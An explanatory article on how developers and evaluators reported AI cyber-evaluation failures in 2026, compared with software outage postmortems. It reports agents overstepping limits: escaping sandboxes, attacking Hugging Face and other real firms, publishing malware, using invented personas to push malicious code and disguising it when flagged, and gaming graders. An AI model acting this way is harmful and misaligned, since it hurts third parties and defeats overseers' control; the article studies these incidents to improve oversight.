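# Public incident reports after frontier AI evaluation failures

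## Evaluation failures and the incidents disclosed in 2026

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do. Developers, the companies that build the models, usually run evaluations before they release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of the day. Governments and specialist firms run them too. Sometimes an evaluation gives a false result or harms people who had no part in it. A public incident report is a published account of such a failure. Somebody has to decide whether to publish one, what it should say and who should write it.

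Software companies have long written incident reports about outages. Similar reports on AI evaluations became a recognizable genre in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed within about two weeks of each other that models had attacked real computers or people during testing.

### What a cyber evaluation consists of

The incidents arose during cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computer systems. A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, also used to train human security experts. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model receives a fictional scenario, is told that secret information (the "flag") is on another machine on the network, and has to break in and retrieve it by whatever method it finds. A cyber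 range is a larger version that simulates a network of several machines. ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of OpenAI's incident, consists of 898 tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws.

A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that gives it a task, tools and a score. Engineers call a model working this way an agent. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for days. The actions run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to contain their effects. Some sandboxes are more isolated than others. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it cut some sandboxes off from the internet but still let agents fetch software packages through an internal service.

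Each run produces a transcript, which records the agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before and between actions. Investigators rely heavily on transcripts. When Anthropic reports that a model recognised a target as real, it bases that claim on what the model wrote.

Testers also switch off some of a model's protections beforehand so that they can measure its skill. A released model comes with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous activity, and often with further instructions and monitoring. If a model scores badly on a hacking test with all of these in place, it may lack the skill, or a filter may have stopped it. Developers want to know which, because the model's skill determines how strong the safeguards at release need to be.

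Evaluators differ in how many safeguards they remove for testing. Anthropic removed the classifiers and the usual monitoring but kept its models' safety training. OpenAI also reduced its models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks. AISI has permission from developers to disable their classifiers, and it also gave agents open internet access in its cyber ranges. Safety then depends mostly on the sandbox, or whatever is used in place of one. Anthropic writes that testing without the usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

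### Two ways to fail, and who needs to know

In a containment failure, the model reaches systems that the testers meant to keep it away from. In a measurement failure, the test measures what its designers intended inaccurately or not at all. An event can be both. For example, if an agent gets onto the internet without permission and looks up the answers, it has escaped containment, and its score reflects its ability to search. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but happened not to.

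Containment failures are harder to keep quiet than wrong scores, which people outside the laboratory may never notice. A containment failure has an outside victim, who may notice the damage before the laboratory does.

Staff, regulators and the public want different things from a report. A developer's own engineers need enough detail to repair the fault and recognise it when it recurs. In late May, one internal team at OpenAI saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the agents had built a message board.

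*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for the "chain of events" behind an incident and a "root cause analysis", though the EU had not yet described how to conduct one. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 and named the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the bill requires reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it would not require anyone to report that break-in.

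The public is the widest audience. Some members have an urgent practical interest because they own the systems that the models attacked or run similar ones.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The first disclosure came from the victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it reported an intrusion into its production systems, which serve real users. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from end to end. The company had analysed a log of more than 17,000 events and informed law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible.

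Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing in an internal cyber evaluation. The full technical report, published on 26 August, describes events that began well before July.

In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. One of the first was a request for a missing file. The notes grew into a message board, and by 26 May some agents had also reached the internet, which OpenAI had not intended. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Heavy agent traffic brought the shared service down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, applied fixes and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

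By the next day agents were back on the internet, with a new message board. This time they had exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software inside OpenAI's network. Some were stuck on their ExploitGym tasks and reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed, combined them with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, and broke in between 11 and 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

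An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. The internal model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and its training had emphasised persistence and collaboration between agents. Some agents expressed doubts in their reasoning. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against the goal of finding a solution.

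The difficulty of the tasks was a significant factor. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's developers had speculated that a few tasks might be impossible, as Fortune (2026) noted in its coverage of the technical report.

Most of the agents had already worked out the correct flag from public material. But they had read that ExploitGym's grader also checks whether a model found the flag by the intended route, so in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer. OpenAI's internal version of the grader made no such check, so the extra effort did not improve their scores, and a flag obtained by cheating could pass for a real solution. The evaluation therefore had a measurement failure as well as a containment failure.

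On 19 July, OpenAI's security staff received the decisive alert about activity in the company's own network, and they connected it with Hugging Face the next day. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release". A week later it clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, investigated the models' behaviour and published separately.

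### Three organisations, three Claude models

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched some 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All three cases arose in the evaluation environment of Irregular, a firm that tests models for several developers. Claude had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected. Claude therefore did not have to break out of the test environment, and it then used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords.

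In the first case, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and attacked it. The model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data, the most serious impact of the three cases. In all four runs it eventually wrote that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

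Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, it had written that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the environment was staged, because it did not recognise the certificates that secured its connections and took the machines' date, 2026, as proof of staging, though both the certificates and the date were genuine. Mythos 5 never revisited that conclusion, even when automated scanners began to install the package.

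The third and newest model was an internal model Anthropic used for research. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it noticed that the compromised machine was in a cloud account unconnected to the challenge. It concluded that the target was real and stopped without prompting.

Anthropic calls the pattern across the three incidents "consistent with" a trend of newer models responding better, but adds that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. That caution deserves more weight than the pattern, because the scenarios differed, the models came across different clues, and the newest model had already broken in by the time it stopped.

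In September, Anthropic added a fourth case to the count in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first search had missed this case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, but by the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it named two alignment problems alongside the operational one.

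### The August disclosures

AISI's case differs from the others because nobody had tried to keep the agents offline. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The institute had been running a cyber-range challenge on seven models, with 122 runs in total. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

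Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so there were fewer separate events than actions. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, which it mistook for a way into its simulated target. It invented people and used them to press the project's maintainer for approval. When an outsider publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent altered its submission to look harmless and had a second invented user vouch for it.

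The outsider was Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, whose account appears in SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and he began to doubt his finding until he ran the code in his own sandbox and confirmed it. The maintainer refused the submission.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, which makes the attempt a near miss, but it writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It also stresses, correctly, that no agent escaped its sandbox. The agents did, however, go beyond what the testers had authorised, although the testers mostly had not written those limits down. OpenAI (2026) explained in its own post on 4 August that the instructions listed which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not,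 but gave no explicit rules for using the open internet.

Another problem with the measurements was that in a number of runs the agents received the wrong prompt, which led them to think the challenge had no solution within the rules. This error cannot explain everything, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled filters. AISI, however, had not anticipated behaviour this severe, and it could not say when the agent believed it was acting in the real world. XenoSpectrum reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that later analyses by Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but that the two disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved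 training or because they could tell they were being evaluated.

OpenAI's post also disclosed a separate case. Irregular had told the company on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during a capture-the-flag test, then found and used credentials for operating the site. The case closely resembles Anthropic's first incident. In both, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and the model had wrongly been told it was offline.

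Meta was the next to disclose an incident, on 5 August. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Star, 2026). The Information, citing sources, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the internal environment of the company it breached. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). Irregular's spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Three developers' disclosures therefore trace back to one evaluator's environment.

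The last case of the summer came from a tester, Frontier Security, which was evaluating Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A misconfigured sandbox let the model reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it looked up answers there. The Next Web (2026) emphasised that the model hacked no one. This is the clearest and least harmful example of both kinds of failure occurring in one event.

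Frontier Security argued that the Kimi K3 incident was more worrying than the American cases because Kimi K3 was already publicly available, whereas those cases involved unreleased models or deliberately lowered safeguards. The argument has some merit, although reading answers on a public site is weak evidence that a model is willing to break into companies. Frontier and AISI also disagreed about who was at fault for the open route out of the sandbox. Frontier had built the environment with Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework, and AISI replied that users are responsible for configuring the sandbox, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*.

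### What readers asked for

Complaints about the reports began almost as soon as the reports did. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, set the victim's 23 pages against the few lines that OpenAI had added to its first post. A letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) about Meta's case raised the question of who authorises reduced safeguards during an evaluation. In September Representative Casar's office (2026) told OpenAI that its answers were insufficient and that it had failed to release the logs he had asked for. From these demands, and from the gaps and revisions in the accounts themselves, one can assemble the questions that a report on a failed evaluation has to answer:

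- What prompted the report, and how long after the event did it appear?
- Which model was under test, with which safeguards off, and who approved that?
- What did the model do, to whom, and on what dates? How hard did the investigators look for further cases?
- What did the model's own reasoning show about whether it took the target to be real?
- How much of the cause lay in the sandbox, how much in the task or the prompt, and how much in the model?
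- Does the evaluation's score still mean anything?
- Who wrote the account, and has anyone independent seen the transcripts?
- What did the authors leave out, and for what reason?
- What has changed since, and who is responsible for seeing it done?

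## How software companies write up outages

Software companies have been writing up their own outages for years. The best-documented method comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping large online services running, which began at Google and in the web industry around it. Google published the method in a book, *Site Reliability Engineering*, and a companion workbook so that other organisations could use it.

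Software companies write up outages in documents called postmortems. Google's book chapter *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a record of an incident that covers its impact, what people did to contain it, its root causes and the follow-up work meant to prevent a repeat. Google circulates its postmortems mainly among its own staff. Cloud providers' public reports on large outages follow a similar outline, but they tend to leave out the details an outsider would need to check on the repairs.

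### From trigger to circulation

The process starts before anything breaks, because Google wants each team to settle in advance which events call for a postmortem. Common triggers are:

- downtime or degraded service that users can see, beyond a set threshold
- any loss of data
- an on-call engineer having to step in, for instance to undo a release or reroute traffic
- a repair that takes longer than a set time
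- a failure of monitoring, which usually means that a person had to discover the problem

Anyone with a stake in an event can ask for a postmortem as well.

During an incident, the responders keep a running log. Google's *Example Incident State Document* lists an incident commander and leads for operations, planning and communications, and the communications lead keeps the summary up to date. The postmortem's writers later take the timeline from the log, so they don't have to reconstruct events from memory.

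Once the service is back, one person takes charge of the postmortem with help from several collaborators, as Google advises in the workbook chapter *Postmortem Culture*. Everyone who took part in the incident should contribute, since a team writing alone can easily overlook contributing factors. The owner states the impact in numbers, using an informed estimate where nobody took a measurement. The owner also describes the trigger, which is the event that set off the failure, and the root cause, which is the weakness that was already there.

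In *Postmortem Action Items* (2017), Google engineers say that at least some corrective actions must limit the damage from similar incidents and others must prevent them. According to the workbook, each action also needs an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that someone can verify. Instead of "improve monitoring", which is too vague to verify, an action could be to add an alert that fires when more than a stated percentage of machines disappears.

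Senior engineers then review the draft. They check whether the team preserved the key data, assessed the impact completely, analyzed the cause deeply enough and gave the fixes the right priority. Google considers an unreviewed postmortem as good as nonexistent. The finished document goes to everyone in the company who might learn from it, without information that identifies users. Some offices run reading clubs for old postmortems, and new engineers re-enact past incidents with the original commander in the room.

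Because its teams share a template, Google can also analyze incidents together. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017 and reports that new software releases triggered 37% of outages and configuration changes another 31%.

The workbook illustrates this with a real accident. Google's engineers were retiring a rack of servers, and part of the process failed, so they ran it again. This time the list meant to limit which machines the software wiped came back empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as no limit. Within minutes it had erased the disks of all Google's machines of that type worldwide. Few users noticed, because other data centres had room for the traffic.

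Google prints two postmortems of this accident, a deliberately bad one and the real one its engineers wrote. The bad one comes out four months late and goes only to the team involved. It has four owners, gives no figure except the duration, and puts all the blame on one engineer. Its only preventive measure is to "make humans less error-prone". The real one circulated in under a week, and every action in it had an owner and a tracking number. Google reports that the fixes from the real postmortem made a similar incident three years later far smaller.

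### The sample postmortem

The book's model document, Google's *Example Postmortem*, describes an outage of a fictional search engine for the works of Shakespeare. Although the content is humorous, the document has all the parts of a full postmortem.

The document starts with the date, the names of its three authors and a status line, which lists the document as finished and the corrective actions as still in progress. The one-sentence summary is that the search engine was down for 66 minutes after the discovery of a new sonnet. The authors estimate the impact as 1.21 billion lost queries and no lost revenue.

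Very heavy load and a resource leak together caused the outage. Whenever somebody searched for a word that was not in Shakespeare's known works, the program failed to release a resource. Such searches were normally too rare for anyone to notice the leak. The new sonnet contained one of these words, and many people searched for it.

The timeline runs minute by minute. News of the sonnet breaks at 14:51, traffic rises 88-fold at 14:53, and the outage begins at 14:54. At 14:55 alerts reach an engineer, who declares an incident at 15:01. A colleague finds the leak at 15:18. The outage ends at 16:00, and the incident ends at 16:30 after half an hour of normal service. Most entries name the person who acted, but the 15:34 entry, which records the discovery of a tenfold error in the team's whiteboard calculations, doesn't name the person who found the error or the person who made it.

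A section on lessons covers what went well, what went badly and "where we got lucky". Monitoring raised the alarm quickly, but the team was out of practice with this type of failure. The team was lucky that a mailing list of Shakespeare enthusiasts had the text of the sonnet and that the server logs pointed to the leak. Google explains in a footnote that the part on luck is really for near misses. It records how much worse things could have been, which a plain account of the damage would leave out.

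The postmortem then lists nine corrective actions, each with a type, an owner and a status. Three are done. One of the others is to schedule a rehearsal of the same failure, and another is to freeze new releases for about a month because the service has used up its allowance of downtime. Apart from the freeze, none has a date, so readers can't tell when a repair is overdue, even in a postmortem offered as an example.

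### Blamelessness and the objection to it

Attributing an outage to an unsigned arithmetic error is an example of blameless writing. A blameless postmortem identifies what contributed to an incident without accusing any person or team. Writers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. Google traces the idea to healthcare and aviation, where mistakes can be fatal.

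Blameless reviews are meant to encourage candour. The people who know most about an accident are often the ones whose actions caused it, and if they expect punishment, they have reason to withhold or cover up facts that the investigation needs. Blamelessness also lets investigators focus on why someone had wrong or incomplete information, which an organisation can fix, rather than on who made the mistake. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, includes this rule in its incident review form. The instructions in GitLab's *Incident review for 2022-11-30* (2022) state that a root cause can "never be a person" and suggest writing "engineer on-call" instead of a name.

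The evidence that this works is mostly testimony. Google credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages but gives no figures. It cites an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes. He described the episode at a company-wide meeting in 2014, to applause, and colleagues gave him two bonuses. But he had undone the release at once, so they may have been rewarding his quick recovery as much as his honesty. Courtney Nash, who studies public incident reports, goes further than Google on candour in *Tales from the VOID* (2022), arguing that root cause analysis can itself make people at work less willing to admit mistakes.

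The usual objection to blameless writing is that it lets people escape responsibility. In Google's workbook, an imaginary vice-president raises this objection in a meeting, saying that somebody must have known beforehand that this was a bad idea and asking why nobody listened to that person. An engineer replies by asking whether there were warning signs "we could have heeded", and why people might have dismissed them.

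That reply recovers most of the useful information, but it does not fully answer the objection. If a manager overruled a warning to meet a deadline, investigators should find out whether the manager had good intentions rather than assume it from the start.

Google's ownership rules call for a named person to be in charge of the postmortem and of every corrective action, on the ground that declared ownership creates accountability. This makes someone responsible for the fix without blaming anyone for the mistake. It can work well inside a company, where colleagues can look up whether the owner has finished. It works much less well in public, because companies usually remove the owners' names before they publish, so readers can't tell who made the mistake or who is responsible for fixing it.

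Blamelessness is also meant to protect individual employees, and the argument for it doesn't extend to the company as a whole. An outside critic can hold a company accountable without looking for an engineer to blame. After Google Cloud's outage in June 2025, for example, BTW Media called the bug narrow and said the failure of accountability lay in the system's architecture.

### Four public outage reports

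Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has a written rule that it will publish a summary after any issue with "broad and significant customer impact" that disables a significant share of a service, and after a total power failure or a significant network failure. The word "significant" gives AWS a good deal of discretion over when to report. Each summary has to cover the scope of the impact, the contributing factors and the actions taken, and it stays online for at least five years. AWS lists 18 summaries since April 2011.

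The most recent report on that list is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). It makes a useful comparison with GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), Cloudflare's report on its 18 November outage (2025), and Google's report on its 12 June 2025 cloud outage, which Ventrata, a customer, reproduced in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

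| Outage | Length | Full report appeared | Signed by | Promised fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab.com, 31 January 2017 | About 18 hours | After 10 days | Chief executive | 15, of which 13 have public ticket numbers |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | About 3 hours | Within 2 days | Nobody | 7, without owners or dates |
| AWS, 19–20 October 2025 | 14 hours 32 minutes | Within the week | Nobody | Several, without owners or dates |
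| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | 5 hours 46 minutes, with the worst over after about 3 | The same day | Chief executive | 4, without owners or dates |

The standby copy of GitLab's main database had fallen behind, and an engineer trying to repair it deleted the data directory on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped the deletion within a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes were already gone. GitLab then discovered that it had no usable daily backup. The backup program had been failing because of a version mismatch, and the receiving mail server had rejected the emails that should have warned the staff. GitLab restored its data from a copy that an engineer had made by hand about six hours before the deletion, for an unrelated test. It estimated that it had permanently lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

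GitLab was unusually open about the outage. While the site was still down, it announced on Twitter that it had accidentally deleted production data and linked to its engineers' live notes, as InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) recounts. It also streamed the recovery on YouTube to a peak audience of around 5,000. GitLab (2017) then published a short notice on 1 February. This openness brought the company some free expertise. In EnterpriseDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017), published the same day, a developer of the database software thanked GitLab for posting the details and described a recently fixed bug that might have contributed.

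The full postmortem uses the five whys, a technique in which investigators ask why something happened, then repeatedly ask why of each answer. GitLab asked 13 such questions in two chains. The last was why nobody had regularly tested the backup procedure, and the answer was that nobody was responsible for it. GitLab reached this conclusion without blaming the engineer who had typed the command. The engineer had put their own name in the live notes, and GitLab said it would redact names in future. The postmortem has no deadlines for the fixes, and the period of lost data ends at midnight in one passage and at 23:30 in another.

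Google's outage started with code that it had added two weeks earlier to the system that checks whether each request is within a customer's quota. The code could not handle policies with blank fields. Google had released it region by region as a precaution, but the faulty part never ran during the release because no policy used it yet. On 12 June a policy with blank fields was added. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and the checking program crashed in every region. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had finished switching off the faulty code within 40. Some larger regions took longer to recover, up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one, because all the restarting programs queried the same database at once.

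Google acknowledged that the code lacked two safeguards, proper error handling and a feature flag, which lets engineers turn a feature on gradually. It wrote that with a flag, they would have caught the problem in testing. It also said its first public notice came about an hour late because the outage had taken down the status page too. It did not give the number of customers or requests affected, or say where the blank fields came from, though its preliminary account had blamed an automated update, according to thenote.app's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates* (2025).

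AWS had to explain a more complicated failure in DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. One AWS component writes plans that list the current addresses, and three independent copies of another component apply them. On the night of 19 October, one copy was running very slowly. A faster copy applied the newest plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy had checked that its plan was current only at the start, so it overwrote the new plan with an outdated one. The clean-up then deleted the outdated plan, which removed every DynamoDB address in the region. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers repaired it by hand.

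Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but by then other systems had built up backlogs that took most of the following day to clear. AWS gives times to the minute for a long list of services and admits that engineers had no established procedure for recovering the system that manages its servers. It does not explain why the component that started the chain of events was so slow, or say how many customers were affected. Amazon's accounts also differ on when the outage ended. AWS's summary gives 2:20 PM on 20 October, but Amazon had earlier announced 3:01 PM, and according to the same summary some customers' data warehouses remained unavailable until 4:05 the next morning.

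Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, caused its own outage by changing the permissions on a database. The change made a routine query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software uses to recognise bots. The file then exceeded the software's fixed limit on entries, and the software crashed. A new file went out every five minutes, and at first only some were faulty, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers mistook this for an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, then went down by coincidence, which made an attack seem more likely.

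Of the four companies, Cloudflare published fastest and revealed the most about its own confusion. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted the report the same evening (Krebs on Security, 2025), with the faulty query, the code that crashed and a screenshot of the internal chat in which staff suspected an attack. The report did not include the number of affected sites or an explanation of how the change got past testing. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring service, noted another outage on 5 December. Cloudflare had given no dates for its fixes, so readers could not tell which of them should have been in place by then.

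The time taken to publish an incident report varies even within one company. Google published its report on its global outage in June 2025 within two days. Google Cloud (2026) posted its incident report on 25 July for a cooling failure in one of its European zones on 15 July 2026. Google Cloud (2026) posted the full report on 4 November for a power failure in another European zone on 19–20 October 2026.

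All four companies apologised and explained the mechanism of the failure in enough detail for an engineer elsewhere to learn from it. They were much weaker on impact and follow-up. GitLab was the only one to give counts of what was lost or to give readers a way to track the repairs.

### How complete the public record is

Four well-known reports from large companies give too favorable a picture of how the industry writes up outages. Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) used a much wider sample in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*. They chose 32 popular internet services, including Gmail, WhatsApp, Netflix and several cloud platforms. For each service, they searched the web for outages in each month from 2009 to 2015 and read the first 30 results. This produced 1,247 news stories and company postmortems about 597 outages, and at least four of the researchers reviewed each outage. They did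 not guess at details that a source left out, such as whether a person or a bug had caused "a configuration problem".

The public record included the duration of 69% of the outages, the root cause of 40% and the method of repair for 24%. These figures measure what a diligent outsider could find out, not the quality of the companies' own postmortems, because most of the material may have come from journalists and some outages had no postmortem. Gunawi and colleagues say one reason durations are so often available is that customers can time an outage themselves. Information about causes and repairs depends on what the company chooses to reveal.

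The researchers warn that their collection misses small outages and leans towards popular services, which attract more coverage and tend to publish more. One social media service averaged 23 outages a year, far more than any other, mostly because it announced so many itself. A company that reports conscientiously can therefore look less reliable than one that keeps quiet. The researchers anonymised the services in their statistics and asked readers not to rank them.

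Verica, a software company, started the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) in 2021 to try to collect public incident reports in one searchable place. Nobody had done this comprehensively before, according to USENIX, an association for computing professionals. ITOps Times reported that the database launched with 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, dating from 2008 to September 2021. Verica found that only a quarter of the reports identified a root cause and fewer than 1% dealt with near misses. By the second edition in 2022, the database held nearly 10,000 incidents from just under 600 companies.

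The low figure for root causes may not be a shortcoming, although Verica's announcement presented it as one, in that so few companies "took the time". Nash, who led the research, doubts that looking for a single root cause is a good idea, and in her view a report that describes several contributing factors may be better. The VOID researchers were also sceptical of the average time to repair, another staple of outage reporting. A few very long incidents distort the average, so it is a poor measure of whether a company is improving.

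Even the length of a single outage depends on who measures it and what they count. The preliminary account of Google's June 2025 outage gave three hours. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025), written from a customer's side, gives 2 hours 56 minutes, and Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a log of the status page, gives 7 hours 27 minutes. The longest figure includes the time until Google declared the incident over, well after most of its services had recovered.

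Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019) found that providers could be "disarmingly open" about outages but more often said little or nothing, and sometimes did not admit that one had happened. Some people in the industry wanted mandatory reporting, as some countries have for security breaches, but the institute thought this unlikely. The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 now requires cloud providers to notify the authorities of significant incidents and to send them a final report that covers the likely root cause. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) still found no standard way to evaluate the reliability of cloud services, and noted that cars, by contrast, have public safety bodies that examine failures.

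### From outages to evaluations

Much of the postmortem format would work unchanged for a failed AI evaluation. OpenAI would have benefited from setting criteria in advance for when a postmortem is required. Google's criteria include an engineer having to step in, as OpenAI staff did when agents overloaded a shared service on 4 July 2026. A team following those criteria would have had to write a postmortem whether or not anyone outside had noticed. It is impossible to know whether the postmortem would have uncovered the agents' message board before they returned to the internet, but it would at least have given people a reason to ask where the traffic was coming from.

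The section on luck suits evaluation failures just as well. In AISI's case, a student's vigilance and a maintainer's refusal kept malicious code out of a public project, so an account limited to actual damage would have contained almost nothing.

The search for a broken part carries over less easily to AI evaluations, and Google's engineers have begun to doubt how far it works even for ordinary software. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a day in 2019 when Google Maps could not find most places in Japan. Google's postmortem was thorough and clear, but the book uses the case to introduce outages in which no single component fails. Google is now trying out Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) as part of a rethink of why incidents happen. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) compares a related method with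 conventional root cause analysis, using an incident in which Google Maps showed wrong names for some American cities after a new dataset had passed its evaluation. AISI's case is similar in that no sandbox broke.

The largest difference is who can see the failure. Gunawi and colleagues observed that a cloud company cannot keep an outage quiet by apologizing internally, since customers notice within minutes and the press soon after. Outsiders can also check the company's account. Cloudflare gives two starting times for its outage, 11:20 in the text and 11:28 in the timeline, and readers can compare both with measurements from ThousandEyes (2025), which show services beginning to fail at about 11:30.

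When a cloud provider publishes a report on an outage, it is largely deciding how to describe something everyone already knows about. An evaluation has no customers to notice a failure, so the developer or evaluator often decides whether anyone will hear of it at all. Hugging Face noticed the break-in but could not tell whose model was responsible, and Anthropic found its cases by searching its own transcripts.

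Software companies face the same choice over their near misses, which people outside the company usually don't see. Nobody knows how many near misses occur, so nobody can calculate what share companies report. But although the industry has been writing postmortems for decades, near misses account for fewer than 1% of the public reports that Verica collected.

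## When a report is owed, and how soon

Near misses rarely reach the public record, because the company that had one usually decides whether to mention it. A trigger takes some of that decision away. It is a rule, set in advance, that a certain kind of event calls for a report. Google's engineers have triggers for outages, but most failed evaluations interrupt no service and lose no data, so developers need different ones. Four kinds of event are good candidates:

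- harm to a third party, including any entry into its systems or accounts
- loss of containment, even if the model touches nothing outside the company
- a near miss
- a wrong result that fed a decision about releasing a model or about its safeguards

A trigger also has to specify who the report is for, since some events call for an internal report but not a public one. OpenAI's case is a good test because its staff noticed signs of trouble three times before agents broke into Hugging Face.

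### The early signals at OpenAI

The first sign came in late May, when an internal team noticed the message board and the unauthorized internet access. This was a loss of containment, so it would have required an internal report.

On 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents in an unrelated research run found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used them to create a repository and set up an application on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July break-in, and it does not say whether the team that noticed the internet access knew about the tokens. Someone writing a mandatory report would have had to ask where the agents had gone online. If they had found out, OpenAI would also have owed Hugging Face a warning, more than six weeks before the break-in.

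After the alert of 27 June, responders worked out that agents were using a shared service as a message board and as a route to other machines, but the run continued. That may have looked reasonable at the time, but the decision to report an incident is separate from the decision to stop a run. A containment trigger would have required an internal report even while the run continued. The fourth trigger might also have applied, because agents that swap notes across separate runs are no longer being measured individually. As far as the responders knew, nobody outside OpenAI was affected, so there was no case yet for a public report.

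By 5 July the case for an internal report was much stronger, because responders investigating the outage had found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the shared service. Under almost any severity scale, this calls for a full postmortem before the evaluations restart, and OpenAI restarted them two days later.

OpenAI did make one outside report promptly. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes the software behind the shared service, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Security teams have an established practice for reporting flaws to suppliers, which OpenAI followed within a day, but it had no equally established practice for reporting what its agents had done.

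The best argument for an internal report on 27 June is that eight days later, the leaders handling the 5 July compromise still did not know about the message board. A short document sent to the right people would have told them. They might still have restarted the evaluations on 7 July, but they would have known that the agents cooperated. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and Axios put this point in the headline of *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

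### How severe is severe enough

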